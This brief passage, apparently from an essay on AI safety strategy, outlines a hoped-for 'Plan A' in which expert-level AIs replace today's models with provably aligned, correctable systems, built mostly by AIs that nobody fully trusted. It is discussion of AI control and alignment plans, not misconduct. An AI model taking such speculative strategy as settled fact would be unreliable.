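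Alexander hopes that Plan A will end with something like Dalrymple's proofs. In his best case, the expert-level AIs replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction. Guaranteed-safe AI would then arrive in the last years of the delay, developed mostly by AIs that nobody fully trusted.
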